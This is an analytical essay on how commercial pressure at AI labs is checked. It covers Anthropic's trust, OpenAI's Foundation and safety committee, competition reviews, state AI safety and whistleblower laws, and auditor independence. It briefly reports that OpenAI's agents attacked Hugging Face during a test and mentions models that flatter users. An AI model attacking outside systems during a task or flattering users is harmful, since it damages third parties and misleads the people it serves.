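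The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. In a statement Anthropic published, he praised a new trustee's background in law, governance and international affairs. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Trustees with this background can probably judge whether a chief executive is honest with the board, but they would need to rely on advisers to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and the best-informed advisers work for Anthropic.

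The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade its appointees on the board to dismiss him, or replace them with directors who would.

### Who can overrule the trust

For years, critics doubted that the trust could do anything investors disliked. AI Lab Watch objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. The agreement that governs the trust was still private in October 2026, according to loops. The company charter then in force required the trust's own consent, as well as large majorities of several other classes, to convert the trust's Class T share into an ordinary share. From this, loops inferred that any power to abolish the trust without its consent must be in the private agreement.

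In EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, scholars summarizing their own law paper explain that a supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders could end the trust and remove its directors. They call this power a "kill switch" and approve of it, because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them are less likely to act rashly. Someone who wants the trust to resist investors would see the same provision as the trust's main weakness.

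The IPO seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. In thezvi's reading of the public prospectus, the founders can overrule it if the employees join them. Stokel-Walker says any change to the structure would be very difficult because it needs substantial agreement from several parties. Both accounts can be true, since winning over the employees could be hard.

If thezvi is right, the trust is vulnerable to the people it is supposed to watch, and no longer mainly to outside investors. It could restrain Amodei if the founders disagreed among themselves or the staff sided with the trustees, but not if the founders and employees agreed with each other.

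The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people who have given up some of their financial interest, but not always to those with the least left. An early employee who owns a million shares and pledges half of them gets far more votes than a recent recruit who pledges all 1,000 of theirs, but still has a financial interest in the remaining 500,000.

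Founder control ends once most of the founders have left. The Class F share then disappears, and the Class E shares expire with it. The Standard reports that the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. This would slow any attempt by outsiders to take over the seats that shareholders elect. After founder control ends, the trust would have the most influence over how the company is run. thezvi expects this to happen only after Anthropic has built the systems it considers most dangerous, in which case the trust will be weakest when its founders most expected to need it.

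Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T share. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but they would have only the balancing duty to guide them.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company. It kept this power under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, when the state agreed not to oppose the company's reorganisation. The Foundation can also veto major transactions, according to EIN Presswire's summary.

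The memorandum lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee order changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The legal scholars describe the committee's power more broadly, as covering any company action related to safety and security. They add that the commercial company's directors must ignore investors' interests on these matters.

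This is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. An Anthropic director may weigh lost sales against the risk of an accident, whereas an OpenAI director deciding a safety matter may not consider lost sales at all. The effect of the stricter rule therefore depends on what qualifies as a safety matter. A model's skill at hacking clearly qualifies, but one director might see a tendency to flatter users as a safety problem while another sees it as a question of product design, and the second director could take revenue into account.

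Legal scholars found that the OpenAI Foundation had appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's commercial board. If the Foundation considers overruling the company, most of its directors will be reviewing a decision they helped to make. Whitehead notes in a May 2026 guest essay, *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, that many of these directors joined after Altman's return in 2023. Shared directors do know the business, however, and a separate board might learn of a problem only after a launch.

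OpenAI has made exceptions for two people with technical expertise. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

The Foundation's shares give it a conflict of interest. If it still held 26% of a company worth $1.25 trillion, its stake would be worth about $325 billion, and a delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would cost it more than $3 billion. Its directors would then have less to give to good causes, though they would not lose money personally. Protecting charitable funds can feel like a better reason to approve a launch than private profit. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for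 profits". She still considers the settlement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit handing out grants with little control over the business.

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI's legal structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers", according to the abstract of his paper reproduced on LexBlog. Delaware wrote its statute for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, but OpenAI used it to bring profit into an organisation that already had such a purpose.

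The October 2025 memorandum may not be permanent either. Fried, a legal scholar whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it should the company's structure make it hard to go public at a good price. OpenAI hasn't announced any such request, but it could seek to loosen the rules this way without breaking them.

### A disputed release at each company

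Suppose each lab has a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. The testers want six more weeks, and the sales staff have customers waiting.

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic | Financial interests involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards | Staff test the model and report on its risks | Many employees own shares |
| Deciding on release | Altman, or someone designated to act for him | Management, unless the board takes over | Amodei's shares, Altman's outside investments |
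| Refusing | The Safety and Security Committee can halt the release | A majority of the board can refuse | The Foundation's stake in OpenAI, any shares that directors own |
| Replacing the directors | The Foundation can remove any of them | The trust can remove four of seven | The Foundation's stake, but none for Anthropic's trustees |
| Changing the overseer's powers | OpenAI and the attorneys general can renegotiate | Founders and employees can overrule the trust | OpenAI's IPO, founders' and employees' shares |

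OpenAI has a clearer procedure than Anthropic for stopping a particular model, because its committee can refuse a release without dismissing anybody. Anthropic's trustees advise the board and management, but if nobody takes their advice, their only strong response is to replace directors, which they might not manage before the launch. Frazier said he had found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires a release decision to go to the board.

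OpenAI's Foundation has stronger power than Anthropic's trustees, but it also has a greater conflict of interest. Its financial stake in the outcome is one of the largest in the world, while the trustees have none. Kolter's separation from the commercial board reduces this problem.

At both companies, a release goes ahead unless the overseers act to stop it, so the model goes on sale if they hear about a danger late or cannot agree. If releases required their approval in advance, a late or divided decision would hold up the release, and management would have a reason to bring them the evidence early.

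A power over releases can also take effect too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had decided to sell the model. If the committee's power is as broad as the legal scholars believe, it could have ordered better monitoring of the tests, but only if it had heard the warnings that employees reportedly gave to executives.

Google DeepMind has no comparable body above its parent company. If its researchers and Google's product managers disagreed about a Gemini release, the dispute would go to Alphabet's management and then to its board, which answers to shareholders. Alphabet's founders hold shares with extra votes, so they can outvote all other shareholders while owning a minority of the company. They could protect a cautious decision from impatient investors, as Anthropic's founders could. But nobody without a financial stake can appoint the board.

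### The crisis of November 2023

Under OpenAI's earlier structure, the non-profit's directors controlled a commercial subsidiary in which investors had bought equity. On 17 November 2023, the directors dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The threat was credible because Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. If the staff had gone, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no employees, and the investors' equity would have been nearly worthless. Altman returned, and most of those directors left.

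The legal scholars believe the directors removed Altman partly over safety concerns, although the independent review attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust. Whatever their reason, the directors failed because the company depended on people who could quit. Many of those people owned equity that the crisis threatened, but they may also have been motivated by loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's poor explanation.

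OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation did not remove the risk that employees would leave in protest, but it gave the safety committee the power to halt a single release, a less drastic step than dismissing the chief executive. Staff who would resign over Sam Altman's dismissal probably wouldn't resign over a six-week delay, so the committee's power may be easier to use than the old board's power to dismiss him.

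The scholars compare the crisis with a dispute at Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, those directors announced that the company would not renew the licence of its Israeli distributor. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestments by several US states followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022, Unilever gave the distributor what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes.

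At OpenAI, too, the directors may have damaged their own cause, since several safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. The scholars conclude that guardians of a mission can do too much as well as too little. They found only three companies with such guardians, so the pattern could easily be chance. An ice cream boycott also has little in common with a disputed safety test. But both cases suggest that a body with a single drastic power may use it badly, or lose it after using it once.

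### Musk's lawsuit

People outside the company have also tried to hold OpenAI to its mission. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it as a non-profit, sued it, claiming it had abandoned its charitable purpose. In May 2026, the court dismissed his case because he filed it too late.

The dismissal leaves open whether OpenAI broke its promises, but it shows how hard they are for a private person to enforce, since even Musk, a former donor who could afford years of litigation, failed. He also had a conflict of interest in defending OpenAI's mission, because he owned xAI and stood to gain from OpenAI's difficulties. The attorneys general of California and Delaware don't have that conflict, and the 2025 agreement gives them specific terms to enforce.

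### What the trust and the committee have done

The trust's recorded actions are all appointments to Anthropic's board. In April 2026, it appointed Vas Narasimhan, and Anthropic said that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston answers "Kinda" when asked whether the trust really elects a majority.

By early October, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, according to loops. The trust had chosen only three of the six remaining directors, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. For a time, the trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one. Trustees who expected a serious disagreement with Amodei would have had a strong reason to fill the seat quickly.

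No published account describes the trust removing a director or the safety committee halting a release. Both labs paused some of their work in 2026, but published accounts attribute those decisions to the companies or their chief executives. Managers may have paused because they expected the overseers to insist, in which case the overseers' powers had an effect without being used. Managers may equally have decided for their own reasons. Minutes showing that managers changed a launch plan after the committee or the trust objected would be good evidence that oversight mattered.

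### Whether structure changes decisions

Lévesque compared the legal forms of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' conduct, then considered how outsiders could enforce their missions. The AI Now Institute published her study on the day of Anthropic's IPO. The three companies' forms differ greatly, and OpenAI's has changed from non-profit to capped-profit company to benefit corporation, so if structure had a strong effect, their behaviour should differ too.

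Lévesque (2026) finds that governance structure mostly doesn't make AI companies keep their promises, and that all three companies she studied end up following the market. In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the study, she concludes that structure alone is not enough and that going public will weaken the companies' incentive to put the mission first.

Her broadest claim, that financial interest wins every such conflict, is too strong. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contract to keep two limits on how the military could use Claude, and it held back Mythos for four months. These decisions also had commercial benefits, but they are hard to explain by revenue alone.

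These examples don't refute her claim about structure, because Anthropic's management made the decisions and no published account attributes them to the trust. An ordinary corporation with the same founders might have made the same decisions. Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of legal form from that of their other differences, such as their leaders and how much money they need.

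The legal scholars' case for taking these bodies seriously starts with the bodies' powers. OpenAI's Foundation could replace the whole commercial board, and its safety committee could stop a model worth billions in sales. Anthropic's trust could replace most of the company's directors. Anthropic thought such powers important enough to warn investors that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. Like its other risk warnings, this is only modest evidence of what Anthropic expects to happen.

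Both sides could be right, since Lévesque is describing what the companies have done and the scholars are describing what their overseers could do. They disagree about whether overseers will use their powers when doing so is expensive. *AI Governance*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, points out that a lab can easily follow its mission when doing so is also profitable. A more informative case would be one in which management wants to launch, the overseers object and a delay would cost a lot, but no such case has become public so far.

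Lévesque also sees some benefit in the IPOs, because securities law makes listed companies more accountable and shareholders can put pressure on them. At Anthropic, that pressure would have to come from lawsuits and publicity, because the founders can defeat any ordinary shareholder proposal. Shareholders with $2 million of stock can now sue over the balancing duty, and any investor can compare Anthropic's conduct with its prospectus.

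## Competition authorities, safety laws and outside auditors

If a lab's own structure constrains it as little as Lévesque found, outsiders have to provide more of the oversight. Competition authorities can examine the contracts between labs and their partners, and safety laws can require labs to publish safety rules and let auditors check them. Legislators wrote most of these laws to address mergers or accidents, so the laws cover conflicts of interest only indirectly.

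### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet to provide information about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it question companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

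The companies had to produce internal documents, which are better evidence of their motives than press releases. But the staff removed names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often learn that "at least one" partnership contained a clause but not which partnership it was.

At least one cloud company could consult with its partner lab's leaders and advise them. Several of the agreements limited what a lab could offer to other cloud companies. One effectively required the lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. Such a clause could reduce safety by preventing a lab from starting with its own service, where it can watch for misuse more closely. The FTC staff describe no case in which a clause had this effect.

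The partners also learned a lot about the labs. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. OpenAI later cited fear of the same practice as a reason for cutting off Cursor. Another document describes a partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need.

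The study also provides useful evidence on circular financing. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams decided on its investment and on the lab's cloud contract. Yet documents suggest that several of the five companies saw the two decisions as linked, and one cloud company listed the prospect of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. A cloud company also noted that it risked little, because it could resell or use the equipment if its partner ran out of money.

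The FTC staff raised three concerns about these terms. First, cloud companies might favour their partners when computing power or skilled engineers are scarce. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. Second, labs might find it too expensive to change supplier. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019, and its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later. Third, cloud companies might use what they learn to build competing products.

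The staff did not conclude that any of this had harmed competition or broken the law. Such a conclusion would have required evidence from other companies. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, went somewhat further and said in the FTC press release that such partnerships can lock labs in and deprive start-ups of what they need. Two Republican commissioners supported part of the report and dissented from the rest (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson became chairman three days later.

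### What US authorities have done since

In *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs wrote that it expected the new administration to look harder at these partnerships. There is little sign of that so far, and no lawsuit against any of the three partnerships is publicly known.

Among competition authorities, the US Justice Department came closest to breaking up a partnership between an AI lab and its investor. After winning its case over Google's search monopoly, it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In March 2025 it dropped that demand and instead asked for advance notice of future AI investments. Anthropic had argued that a forced sale would hurt it and help larger competitors. A lab can therefore defend an investor whose influence worries the authorities, and it may be right to do so because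 it needs the money.

The FTC has continued a broader investigation of Microsoft. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency was questioning competitors about Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios describes that as an AI safety investigation, so it may not cover the cloud contracts. The state attorneys general wrote to the SEC, not the FTC, about Altman's investments.

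### Why the UK reviews stopped early

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same three partnerships and did not open a full merger investigation into any of them. It can open one only if one company has gained enough influence over another, the businesses are big enough in the UK, and no more than four months have passed since the deal took place or its main facts became public.

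Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA’s Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* explains that UK law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice. The highest is legal control, which comes with a controlling interest. Moving up a level counts as a new merger.

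| Partnership | Decision | Influence | Why the CMA went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Anthropic's UK sales did not exceed £70 million, and the two did not reach a 25% share of any UK product or service |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | The influence test failed |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | A high degree of material influence, but not control | Too late to review the influence, and no move up to control |

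The table draws on the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) and *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

In the most revealing case, Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA had not investigated then because OpenAI sold nothing in the UK and the industry was young, and by the time OpenAI mattered, the deadline for investigating had passed. Microsoft's influence could then grow from slight to considerable without triggering a review, as long as it stopped short of control.

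OpenAI first told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that Microsoft had no influence or control over it. It later named five critical inputs through which Microsoft could put pressure on it, and gave examples. Internal documents supported much of the later account. Microsoft could exert "significant pressure" through its control over computing, and the contract gave it a say in how OpenAI sold its technology. In 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead. The published decision omits too much to show whether Microsoft stopped it.

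Other evidence suggested the opposite. OpenAI found new investors, made a deal with Apple and won more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere. The CMA gave particular weight to that last change, which came in January 2025, less than two months before the decision. The investigation may have given Microsoft a reason to loosen its terms, but OpenAI also needed more computing power than it was getting.

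The CMA began its review because of Microsoft's part in Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023. It concluded that Microsoft influenced those events but didn't drive them. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI's staff organised the petition to bring him back. Even so, the CMA thought he might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Microsoft may therefore have helped decide who ran OpenAI, although it had no board seat and no right to appoint a director.

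TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected government pressure to promote growth had shaped the outcome, and notes that the decision came a day after the inquiry formally began. The one-day gap is weak evidence, since the CMA had already invited comments in December 2023, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). A better reason for suspicion is that the government replaced the CMA's chairman in January 2025 with a former head of Amazon's UK business. But an executive director, not the new chairman, signed the Microsoft decision, and its reasoning follows from the legal test.

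### What a test of control can miss

A merger test is meant to find out who runs a company, but a partner can influence a lab's decisions without running it if the lab has a lot to lose by upsetting that partner. SpaceX, for example, can take back computing that Anthropic relies on at 90 days' notice. The CMA treats supply as a possible source of influence, and in Google's case it considered the computing Google supplies to Anthropic as well as its shares and consultation rights. But the CMA would still have to show that SpaceX's position gave it influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, which would be hard because a lab that quietly avoids criticising its supplier leaves no written record of doing so.

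Private terms also make these partnerships harder to review. Google's right to consult with Anthropic's management on significant business issues was in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of it in April 2024, and only because it was looking into Amazon. It then gave the right less weight, partly because other investors had the same or similar rights. That reasoning makes sense if the worry is that Google dominates Anthropic, but it is less convincing if the worry is that several investors, some of them competitors, can all advise the same managers.

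Amazon also has the right to be told first if someone tries to take control of Anthropic, so that it can make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. This might discourage other bidders from preparing an offer, since Amazon could beat it.

Anthropic would probably meet the size test now. Parliament has since raised the UK sales threshold to £100 million, but that is less than 0.5% of what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. A new deal that increased a partner's influence could therefore be open to review. It is too late to review the old deals, but the CMA stressed in Microsoft's case that a partnership may still raise competition concerns even if the CMA lacks the power to review it.

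### Shared directors and merger filings

Section 8 of the US Clayton Act bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. It applies when each has more than roughly $50 million in capital, unless their competing sales are small. The authorities don't have to prove that the person passed on secrets or weakened competition. The usual remedy is for the person to leave one of the boards.

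LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI. The FTC staff note that the overlap lasted more than three years and cite a report that he left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. They don't call the overlap a violation. For much of that time it was unclear how far the two companies competed, and OpenAI's board belonged to a non-profit. But by early 2023 both were selling chatbots, and it would be hard to defend one person sitting on the boards of their commercial companies today.

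The ban is easy to avoid. Section 8 covers directors and officers but not board observers, who can hear the same discussions. After Hoffman left, Microsoft got the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board, and gave it up in July 2024. The section also doesn't stop an investor from owning shares in two rival labs and reading both sets of accounts.

Merger filings have a similar gap. Anyone buying voting shares worth more than a set amount (about $134 million in 2026) generally has to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before closing the deal. A new form that took effect in February 2025 required companies to describe competing products and supply relationships, and to list certain directors and officers who held posts at competing businesses. These overlaps matter most in AI partnerships. A federal court in Texas set the form aside in February 2026, after the US Chamber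 of Commerce sued.

Even the longer form would have left out much of Amazon's and Google's dealings with Anthropic, because non-voting shares normally require no filing and convertible notes require none until they convert into voting shares. The rule is based on voting rights, but most of the cloud companies' power over Anthropic comes from contracts.

### Safety laws

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year, report on new models before releasing them, and report serious incidents. California and New York have similar laws, but Illinois is the first state to also require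 a yearly independent audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes.

| Measure | What it requires | When it applies | Does it reach commercial pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A published safety framework, reports and a yearly outside audit | Disclosure and whistleblower duties from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 | Mostly its results |
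| California SB 813 (bill) | Would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models | No earlier than 2027 | Only its results, and it could add some |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | Would make AI auditors register and limit their ties to clients | No earlier than 2027 | Yes, but pressure on the auditor, not the lab |
| California SB 53, whistleblower rules | Protect staff who report serious dangers or breaches of the law | Since January 2026 | Yes, if someone reports it |

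The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which argues that the three states together have created a national standard in practice. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to verification.

The Illinois auditor, however, checks whether a lab has followed its own framework. If a lab drops a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, an auditor the next year cannot fault the lab for breaking it. The audit makes promises harder to break but also gives labs some reason to promise less.

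The audit can still reveal some effects of commercial pressure. The framework has to cover internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. If a lab's framework requires the safety team to approve a launch, and managers skip that step to meet a sales deadline, the auditor could find that the approval is missing. But the audit is annual, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so many findings will concern models that customers have already stopped using.

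SB 813 and AB 1405 are bills from California's 2025–2026 legislative session. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given labs some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage if their models were certified. This could give labs a financial reason to invest in safety, but it could also make certificates so valuable that labs seek out the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 addresses that problem more directly, with a public register of auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and limits on taking jobs with the companies they audit.

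### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain whistleblowers. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks and report a reasonable belief that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois adds its own confidential channels and protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

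California's law covers reports to managers who can act on them, but it might not have covered the warnings about poor monitoring that two OpenAI employees reportedly gave executives before the Hugging Face attack. An employee worried about a break-in at another company would struggle to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A complaint that OpenAI had broken its published framework would probably have been better protected.

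SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect conversations with outside experts, such as the ones that three safety researchers reportedly had before OpenAI dismissed them. This limit is defensible because a company needs some right to keep secrets, but it means that staff who want a second opinion on whether a danger is real have to get it from colleagues who own shares in the same company.

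Whistleblower laws can expose commercial pressure more directly than audits, because an employee can report the reason a manager gave for skipping a test. They work only if the employee knows the law and is willing to risk a career.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reports, but it has no legal force.

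The board committee may change little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have safety committees, but it could matter more at a company whose board has never had to take responsibility for safety. The promise of an external auditor is more useful, and it would come more than a year before Illinois's audits. But a company that disliked its auditor's findings could change auditors or leave the accord without breaking any law. Its public promise might still have some legal effect, because the FTC can treat a false statement to consumers as deceptive.

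Nvidia, one of the signatories, has a financial interest in what auditors find, because it would lose chip sales if their findings slowed the other signatories down.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors have a duty to the people who rely on their audits, but they are usually paid by the companies they audit. Illinois has kept that arrangement, since each developer hires its own auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

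Auditors' conflict of interest could be worse in AI than in ordinary accounting, where a firm may have thousands of clients. If an audit firm worked for all five of the best-known labs at similar fees, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income from frontier audits. The firm might also hope to sell the labs other services.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who gives access |
|---|---|---|---|
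| Illinois auditor | The lab | The lab | The lab, as part of a legal duty from 2028 |
| METR | METR and the lab agree | Mainly METR's donors | The lab, voluntarily |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | The UK government | Taxpayers | The lab, voluntarily |
| Embedded evaluators | The lab decides whom to admit | Depends on the agreement | The lab, voluntarily |

Refusing a lab's money helps make an evaluator independent, but it isn't enough. METR says that it accepts no payment from labs for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. When it tested GPT-5 in August 2025, it saw sensitive information, and METR itself disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. This kind of control is hard to avoid, because the more an evaluator sees, the more reason a lab has to control what it publishes.

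In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed evaluators, who could see much more than a finished model. With an employee's access, they could read managers' messages about a launch date and observe commercial pressure as it happens, which no other check in this area allows. But the labs still decide how much access to give, and an evaluator who publishes something damaging may not be invited back, even if the lab doesn't pay their salary. A contract that fixed the evaluators' term, access and right to publish would help, especially if someone other than the lab appointed their successors.

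### What happened with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. Then the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, but Moody's switched several years before Standard & Poor's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it was the only one of the two charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's also started charging them in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. This is unusually good evidence that the source of payment changed the judgements, because the bonds were the same.

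The consequences became serious in the 2000s, when banks paid agencies to rate securities built from home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in its 2011 report that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment from the banks was only part of the cause, along with poor models and falling house prices.

Congress responded in 2010 by increasing supervision of rating agencies and requiring them to separate sales from ratings. It also asked the SEC to study a system in which an independent board would assign a rating agency to each new security, so that issuers could not shop around. The SEC studied the system but never adopted it, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

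Financial auditing got a stronger remedy after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The year before, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most other services to companies they audit, gave independent directors the choice of auditor, and created a public body to inspect audits. In 2024, its inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed. They select riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is lower, but inspection has not solved the problem.

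The most encouraging evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

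A state could copy much of this by charging labs a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Finding auditors would be harder than in Gujarat, which had many to choose from, because few people can test a frontier model and many of them have worked for a lab or hope to. Checking the auditors' work would also be harder, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Assigning auditors would still stop labs from picking lenient ones, even without agreement on how to measure danger.

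### What each check can reach

California's memorandum with OpenAI goes further than the other outside checks by giving a committee the power to halt a release. The others can mostly require information, penalise a breach or change ownership.

| Check | What it can see | What it can order | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC study | Private contracts and internal documents | Answers to its questions | Any change in the terms, without a separate case |
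| UK merger review | Contracts, internal documents and market shares | Changes to a merger, or a ban on it | Old deals, small targets, and influence that falls short of the test |
| Ban on shared directors | Who sits on competing boards | Departure from one board | Observers, and investors with shares in both labs |
| US merger filing | Purchases of voting shares, before they close | A delay while the authorities look, and they can then sue | Most non-voting stakes, loans and computing contracts |
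| Illinois SB 315 | From 2028, whether a lab follows its own framework | Publication, reports and audits | A framework that the lab has weakened |
| California whistleblower rules | Whatever an employee reports | Remedies for retaliation | Dangers below the threshold, and talks with outside experts |
| White House accord | What the company shows its auditor | Nothing | A company that stops cooperating |
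| Embedded evaluators | Potentially, decisions as managers make them | Nothing | Anything the lab keeps from them |
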